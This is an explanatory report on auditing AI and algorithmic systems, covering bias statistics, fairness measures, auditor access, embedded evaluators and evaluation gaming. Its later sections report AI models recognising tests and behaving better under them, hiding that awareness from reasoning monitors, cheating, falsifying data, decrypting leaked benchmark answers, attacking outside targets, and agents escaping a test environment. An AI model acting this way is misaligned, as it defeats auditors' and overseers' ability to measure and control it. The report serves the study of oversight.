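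Such a strict standard makes sense when a finding could take a product off the market, but it also causes auditors to miss real gaps. If the goal is to list problems to investigate further, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often better. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged results, for example to 5%. Either way, the auditor has to list the comparisons before seeing the answers. Otherwise a company could pay for 20 tests and publish the most flattering one.

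New York City's formula makes the problem worse because it compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. When there are many small groups, the highest rate is often high just by chance. The city's categories of sex and race combine into 14 groups. If each had 40 applicants and a tool gave everyone a 30% chance of selection, most of the groups would typically have ratios below 0.8. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This helps a little, but it leaves the smallest groups without a ratio.

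Since queries cost money, an auditor may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But the auditor would be wrong to recalculate the p-value after every batch and stop when it first drops below 5%, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the overall risk rises from 5% to about 19%.

Sequential tests solve this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed them during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test munitions without using up more than necessary. A version for matched pairs works as follows:

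1. The auditor starts with a score of 1.
2. When the screener accepts only the man, the auditor multiplies the score by 1.3. When it accepts only the woman, the auditor multiplies by 0.7. If it treats both alike, the score stays the same.
3. If the score reaches 20, the auditor stops and reports a preference for men.
4. If the auditor reaches a maximum number of pairs, set in advance, without the score reaching 20, the auditor reports that the test did not establish a preference.

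The multipliers come from comparing a screener that favours the man in 65% of disagreements with one that favours him in 50%, which gives 0.65 ÷ 0.50 = 1.3 when the screener favours the man and 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7 when it favours the woman. If the screener has no preference, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor checks it. To look for a preference for women as well, the auditor can keep a second score with the multipliers swapped and wait for either score to reach 40.

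The supermarket's screener favoured the man in 70 of 80 disagreements. At that rate, the score would typically reach 20 after about 100 pairs, so the auditor could have skipped most of the 500 pairs. The method is less effective at finding small gaps. In the 1,000-pair example, the score would be only about 11 after the last pair, although the same data were significant under McNemar's test.

### What a clean result proves

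Some tests look for outright failures, such as a screener rejecting an applicant who meets every requirement and should go through. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the screener reads 200,000 such applications a year, it could still wrongly reject nearly 200 people. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure. One failure among n cases raises the limit from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

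The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If an auditor makes 100 small variations on each of 30 résumés, the 3,000 cases may provide little more information than 30 independent ones, so the limit could be close to 10% (3 ÷ 30). The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Tests on English résumés don't reliably show how the system treats Spanish ones. Similarly, 3,000 harmless answers to ordinary questions would not show that a frontier model is safe from someone searching for a wording that makes it help with a weapon.

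Claims that two groups receive equal treatment need similar care, because failing to find a gap doesn't prove there is none. It is better to decide beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, and pass the system only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Suppose the regulator allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The system would pass on the 1,000 matched pairs, where the interval runs from 0.25 to 3.75 points, even though the gap is statistically significant. It would not pass on the 1,000 unrelated cases, because a gap of 6 points remains plausible. This rule also gives companies a reason to want larger tests, whereas a company that only has to avoid a significant result is better off with a small one.

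### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan. A program that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.5. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would not.

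One might instead require equal accuracy, but accuracy can mean several things. The table shows a realistic program that makes some mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Would default, but approved | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

The lender can argue that the program is fair because applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both. A critic can reply that applicants who would default get a loan more than three times as often in group A as in group B. If the lender raised the approval rate for group B's defaulters to 30% to match group A's, it would approve 21 people from group B who would default along with the 24 who would repay, so only 53% of its approved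 borrowers in that group would repay.

No adjustment can remove the conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the three rates in the table are tied together by arithmetic:

share of defaulters approved = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

Here b is the share of the group who would repay, v is the share of approved applicants who would repay, and t is the share of good borrowers the program approves. If b differs between two groups while v and t are equal, the program must approve a larger share of defaulters in one group than in the other, unless it approves no defaulters at all.

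The choice of measure was the main issue in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of White ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were largely correct on the measures they used.

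Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another, so that the effects cancel out in the overall selection rate. To find such cases, Ferrara and colleagues train a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their score. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. Auditors can also use a test from Ferrara, which does not require access to the model's internals, to check whether a gap remains between people with the same relevant qualifications. But someone still has to decide which qualifications are relevant, as with career gaps in the supermarket's case.

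### Who should choose the measure and the threshold

Because a system can pass one measure and fail another, whoever chooses the measure can often decide the outcome. A company that chooses after seeing the results can nearly always find something it passes. It is better for the auditor to choose, but auditors compete for clients, so a company could shop around for the most lenient one. Lam and colleagues, several of whom have carried out New York City's bias audits, argue that an audit needs standardised public criteria, each precise enough for the auditor to say definitively whether the system meets it. They also want a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so regulators and the public can act on it.

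Legislators or regulators should probably set the measure and threshold for each use, after hearing from those the system affects, because deciding whose mistakes matter most is a political question that statistical expertise cannot settle. A hospital might tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a case of sepsis, while a court should be much more reluctant to risk detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Auditors can then decide technical matters, such as how many test cases they need in order to detect a gap of the size the regulator cares about.

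The main argument against a fixed threshold is that developers will aim for it. Raghavan and Kim describe firms that test a model for group differences, remove the data that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This can remove a real source of unfairness, but the model can also pass without anyone understanding why the groups differed. They would combine selection rates with other tests during development, when developers still have training data with known outcomes and can check the model's accuracy for each group. A regulator could likewise require several measures but set a strict limit on only one or two, since the arithmetic above shows that a model can't pass all of them.

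In the United States, a fixed impact ratio would also face the Office of Legal Counsel's objection that employers will hire by race to reach it. That objection is much weaker against a threshold for matched pairs. A screener that treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of their names can meet that threshold by ignoring the names, without favouring anyone.

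## What auditors are allowed to see

The supermarket's auditor showed that the screener favored men's names but could not explain why, because the vendor only let the auditor submit résumés. With the training data, the auditor might have discovered that the screener had learned from ten years of hiring in which managers mostly chose men. The vendor has reasons to withhold that data, since competitors would like to see it too and it contains the personal details of people who never agreed to share them with an auditor.

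### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the auditor uses the product as any customer would, through a public website or a paid programming interface, and needs no one's permission. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition this way, and Rhea and colleagues only had to buy subscriptions. This access is enough to detect anything that shows up in the answers, such as a preference for certain names. But the vendor can change the model partway through the audit without telling anyone, limit the number of queries, or close the account. Many high-stakes products also have no public version, so an outsider can't test the screener with the supermarket's settings.

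A dedicated query interface solves some of these problems. The vendor gives the auditor a fixed version of the system, many queries and sometimes the raw scores behind each decision. Suppose a screener rejects everyone who scores below 50, and gives Emily 49 and Lakisha 31. An auditor who sees only the decisions would record two rejections and miss the 18-point gap.

The vendor can also open such an interface before a product goes on sale. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The GPT-5 tests covered deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work, among other risks.

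Testing a nearly finished model can still come too late. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that some of the worst failures could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, which an auditor can't learn by asking the model questions.

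The next level is logs and records, which show what the system did when nobody was testing it. For the screener, a good log would include each application, the program's version, the score it gave and the manager's final decision, which is enough to calculate selection rates for real applicants. An auditor will miss whatever nobody recorded. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, kept no log of whether staff had filtered candidates by sex.

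Access to a model's internals means access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the intermediate values it calculates on the way to an answer. Karvonen and Marks needed both kinds of access to find and neutralise the pattern that distinguished Black from White applicants. But the methods are still immature, and an auditor who finds that a model represents gender still has to alter that pattern and see whether the answers change to establish that gender affects its decisions. Sharing weights with auditors also creates a security risk, because weights are the most valuable thing to steal.

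Finally, the auditor may read company documents and question staff. This is often the only way to learn that a company ran a test, disliked the result and left it out of its report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But employees can be mistaken, and documents contain only what someone chose to write down, so an auditor should check both answers and documents against logs and tests.

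These kinds of access work best together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with access to each company's most capable internal models and the unedited reasoning those models write before answering.

### Whether outside queries are enough

Under Etzioni and Li's 2019 proposal, auditors would only need to be able to query a system. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that query access is not enough.

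The first argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights is that it helps them find failures. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, and the dangerous ones may be rare, so an auditor who can only submit queries has to guess which to try. With the weights, the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use those calculations to search for inputs that cause failures.

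They also argue that an auditor who can only query a product can't tell which part of it produced a response. Suppose a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison. The model may have refused, or a separate filter may have caught the request. This matters if the company later sells the model without the filter. With deeper access, an auditor could test each part alone, or retrain the model slightly to check for dangerous knowledge that doesn't appear in its normal answers.

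Casper and colleagues would give auditors a model's weights and what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. They argue that black-box tests give developers little help in finding the cause of a failure, and that a model's own explanation may be misleading, as Karvonen and Marks later found with Claude Sonnet 4.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much difference access makes in three simulated audit tasks. The simulations vary how much of the model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make and how large a program the auditor can train to analyse the answers.

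1. In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes.
2. In the manipulation task, the auditor tried to catch a developer who secretly returned the model's answer to a different question. A dishonest vendor could do this by answering with Emily's result whenever the auditor submits Lakisha's résumé. The researchers built 1,500 small models for this test.
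3. In the lie-detection task, the auditor tried to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers took replies by four existing models from a dataset called Liars' Bench. The models had been asked whether statements were true, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user.

The table gives the fairness results as reductions in error. The other results use AUC, the scale Michigan's researchers used for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hidden layer is a calculation step between a model's input and its output.

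| Task | Seeing more of the model | Making more queries | Using a larger analysis program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points, if the program is large enough | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Catching a swapped answer | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
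| Detecting a lie | The hidden layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 replies adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with one | Adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness result supports Etzioni and Li. A gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can measure it from the answers alone. An auditor who wants to measure selection rates should ask for more queries before asking for the weights, but may still need the model's internals to explain a gap.

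The manipulation result supports Casper and colleagues. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries or however much computing power the researchers allowed. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but it is much harder to fake every intermediate calculation that should have led to the false answer.

In lie detection, an auditor could partly make up for poor access with more data. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one hidden layer. How much an auditor gains from access also depends on the model. With the text alone, the AUC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give Mistral's auditor too little access.

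The detectors did much worse on new kinds of lie, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a question from someone who has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was close to 0.5, and extra training examples often made the detectors worse. A real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

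Two of the three tasks used tiny models with only five inputs, and better methods might get more from the same access. The pattern still fits an earlier exercise, cited by Goyal and colleagues, in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

Black-box access also protects trade secrets less well than Etzioni and Li suggested. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data, work out a model's characteristics and train cheaper copies.

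On balance, outside queries are enough to show that a system treats two groups differently, provided the answers are genuine, but not to explain why or to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour. New York's hiring audits could reasonably rely on queries and logs, but an audit of a frontier developer would need more than that.

### When the model works and the system fails

Even an auditor with access to a model's weights can miss faults that arise when people and other software use the model's output. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare such faults with those behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to deal with the resulting errors.

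Suppose the supermarket's vendor adds a third mark, "unsure", for résumés with foreign qualifications, and expects a manager to read them. The supermarket's older applicant database doesn't recognise the new mark, and closes any application that has no decision after seven days. An auditor who tested only the model would see a sensible request for human help, and would miss that the supermarket was rejecting almost everyone with a foreign diploma.

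Human reviewers can also introduce bias when the model itself is fair. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the screener accepts 200 of each. Managers then accept another 60 men and 20 women from the rejected applications. The final selection rates are 52% for men and 44% for women, an impact ratio of 0.85, while a test of the screener alone would give a ratio of 1.

Companies often present human review as a safeguard, so an auditor should test it like any other part of the system. The auditor could give the supermarket's managers résumés with the screener's recommendations attached, after deliberately making some of the recommendations wrong. If the managers accept 95 out of 100 wrong rejections, their review protects very few wrongly rejected applicants. This test requires access to staff, and the supermarket would have to agree to it.

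Auditors so far seem to do little examination of whole AI systems. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated the connections between a system's parts as central to an audit. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method without applying an existing one. Aviation regulators expect evidence from the same level as the possible fault, so a possible fault of the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft.

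### Four levels of assurance

The same argument applies to developers, because a model's safety depends partly on how the company guards and monitors it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the developer provides. If a developer says it blocks requests for help with making viruses, the auditor might test the blocking on a copy the developer supplies and take the developer's word that customers get the same version. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.

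At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them, and looks at risks across the company. In the virus example, the auditor could read the records of past failures, ask engineers whether any product bypasses the block, and check whether employees can use an unblocked model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

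AAL-3 and AAL-4 don't yet exist in practice. At each level the auditor would rely on fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. That standard is very demanding, because the auditor would have to exclude the possibility that the developer had prepared a special model for the audit or was training another one in an undisclosed data centre. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to develop the necessary tools.

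They also suggest ways to protect secrets at every level. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Or an AI system could analyse the material and summarise it for the auditors, who would then need a reason to trust that system. A finding should also lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true, for example when the developer replaces the model.

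### Auditors inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers began to let outside assessors work in their offices, partly because OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation inside OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, they spent six days there, could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

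Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement with METR on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though it can require some redactions.

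In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR based the review on a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data, and could hardly have reached this finding without that access.

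The public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers advance faster. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement, although METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered.

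OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, within a scope agreed for each project.

Two of the projects show how narrow the scope can be. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the aim is to assess how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Because Transluce is mostly checking OpenAI's tests, it might find a gap in them without learning how the model behaves in the cases they miss.

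According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo are spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Answering these questions requires seeing a model throughout its development. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under.

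OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he also concluded that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge.

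The difference matters because an auditor with a fixed scope can investigate only the problems someone anticipated. If Apollo's team found signs of trouble in a part of OpenAI outside its agreement, it would have to ask to see more, whereas an employee could go and look, at least in a company that shares information widely.

### What the law requires companies to show

Legal rights of access matter because companies can end voluntary arrangements. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires that the auditor receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act.

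The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, keep them confidential, and not copy or remove them. It may also restrict note-taking. An auditor could still review a policy document under these rules, but comparing 10,000 log entries would be very difficult unless the developer provided a computer for the analysis.

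The clause doesn't mention weights, queries or interviews. An auditor could argue that a model counts as "material", or that interviews are needed for the detailed assessment of internal controls that the act requires. The developer could respond that the weights are not "reasonably necessary", because checking whether it followed its framework takes less access than judging whether its model is safe. The audit section has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. As a safeguard, the auditor's report must describe the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed, which should expose a very thin audit.

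European law is more specific. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. For the few systems that need outside assessment, the EU AI Act lets a notified body examine the training and test data. The body can also demand the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Illinois could have used a similar sequence, so that developers wouldn't have to expose their models' parameters when a less intrusive check is enough.

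Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026), a California bill introduced on 7 December, would go much further by placing evaluators inside large frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state, rather than the developer, would choose the evaluators. The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure, as Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* (2026).

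Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, which would address Apollo's complaint about late testing. They would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that the public knows about many recent incidents only because companies volunteered the information. An evaluator working on site could notice incidents that the company would prefer not to report.

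Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that California's emergency services office could act on what the state learned by ordering a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. It also reported that some of California's proposals could conflict with the June draft of the Great American AI Act if Congress adopted the draft's pre-emption clause. The ASSURE Act is at an early stage in the legislature and may change considerably.

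### Testing without permission

A few assessors with deep access can't replace the many outsiders who test AI products on their own initiative. Outsiders can choose any product and any question, but they take a legal risk. Many companies' terms of service forbid fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to get around safety filters, and good tests often need all three.

In the United States, researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed algorithm audits in 2014, challenged the law with other researchers who wanted to test hiring websites using invented profiles. In 2020 a federal court in Washington decided that breaking a website's terms of service would not alone be a crime under the act. The Supreme Court narrowed the act the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether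 breaking a restriction written only in a contract could violate it. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, though a test for racial bias may not qualify as security research.

A company can still sue for breach of contract or simply close a researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. A researcher who has spent months testing a language model could lose access overnight, and others may avoid studying companies that seem likely to retaliate.

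Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in a 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Both are needed, because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still can't do much testing if their accounts are suspended.

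Brundage and colleagues want both legislators and developers to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability. For instance, if a tester carelessly published thousands of real patients' records while probing a medical chatbot, those patients should still be able to sue.

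## Preventing systems from behaving differently under audit

An audit result is useful only if the auditor tested the system that people deal with, and if that system treated the test cases like any others. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when a car was running on rollers in a laboratory test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed.

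Volkswagen put software in about 11 million cars to detect emissions tests and lower emissions during them. The regulators' instruments were accurate, but they measured the cars in a state that drivers almost never experienced. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagens on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found excess emissions. The company admitted the deception the following year.

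An AI system can do better in an audit than in use for three reasons. The company may alter the system or its answers for the auditor. Test cases may leak into the training data. The model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

### Companies that change the answers

Meta offers a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. A 2025 Reuters investigation, described in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements it found in Japan. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

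A vendor that knows which cases the auditor will count has to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum is:

answers to change = (true gap − allowed gap) × number of cases in the smaller group

The supermarket's screener selected 48% of 500 men and 36% of 500 women, a gap of 12 percentage points. If the regulator allowed a gap of 5 points, the vendor could pass by changing (0.12 − 0.05) × 500 = 35 of the 1,000 answers. Small groups make the test easier to cheat. With only 50 women in the test, four changed answers would be enough.

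An auditor can also test the wrong system without anyone acting in bad faith. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks in its place. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

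Versions also change during an audit. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that an early variant without the outer safety filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all such requests. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Testing before release lets developers fix such faults, but the October measurements no longer described the model that OpenAI released on 17 November.

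### Test cases that leak

Developers train language models on text from the web, including published test cases. Models that can browse may also find the answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information online. The test's answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and a code-sharing site. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so encrypting published answers is not enough to protect them.

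A leaked test case measures memorization instead of ability or fairness. Suppose the supermarket's auditor publishes its 500 matched pairs and uses them again the next year. If a developer had trained its screener on those pairs, the screener might treat both résumés in each pair equally and still mark down women whose résumés were not in its training data.

General descriptions of tests may help a model too, even if they contain no answers. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter details of specific tests and monitoring methods out of the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam is confident that this would help somewhat but admits the case for it rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

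### Models that recognise a test

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed that a conversation about politics was a test and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examining its internal activations.

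The table's GPT-5.2 figures come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes results from Apollo Research. The Mythos 5.2 figure comes from Anthropic's system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

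| Model | Material | Sign of recognition | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Six kinds of conventional test | Says "test" when asked to classify the transcript | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% for real conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | Mentions it in its reasoning | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Mentions it in its reasoning | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort | 27.7% for GPT-5.5, against the 41.1% |
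| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated behaviour tests | Internal signals of awareness that a judge links to a choice the model makes | 43% | 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rates are not comparable across rows, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. They also depend on the tests used. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being in a test in its own environments, but it warns that the models may sometimes notice without saying so.

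Unspoken awareness of being tested is a serious problem for auditors who only read a model's reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of this awareness and did not always state it. To study the problem, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to recognise tests from ordinary cues, leave a marker each time, and rarely mention the test in its reasoning. A monitor that searched the reasoning for the word "test" would miss most of those cases.

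A model's awareness of being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, so peralice calls it very tentative.

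Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, which reports that misaligned behaviour increased moderately after staff suppressed one such signal. Suppressing other signals had much smaller effects.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

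A model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated network. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, according to OpenAI. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The result would be much weaker evidence of danger if the model attacked only when it had correctly identified a target as fake. But the institute notes that in real incidents, other companies' models have wrongly described parts of an environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

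Auditors can't correct a score by a fixed amount, because they know neither the size nor the direction of the error. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra often recognised the tests, and Apollo had only three days, so Apollo rightly did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

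### Unannounced tests and realistic cases

The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen because the software could not distinguish their road test from ordinary driving. An auditor can similarly test a publicly sold AI product by using it as an ordinary customer and comparing its answers with those from the official audit. This requires only the right technique, though it may break the company's terms of service.

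The supermarket's screener is harder to test without warning, because the auditor can reach it only through the chain's own jobs page. A law would have to let the auditor submit invented applications there, and the auditor would have to withdraw them before managers spent time on interviews. Keeping the date secret also doesn't disguise the cases. A language model may have been trained on accounts of the famous résumé experiments, so an auditor who reuses the applicants' names from those experiments makes the test easy to recognise.

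Auditors can best disguise tests by building them from real material. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

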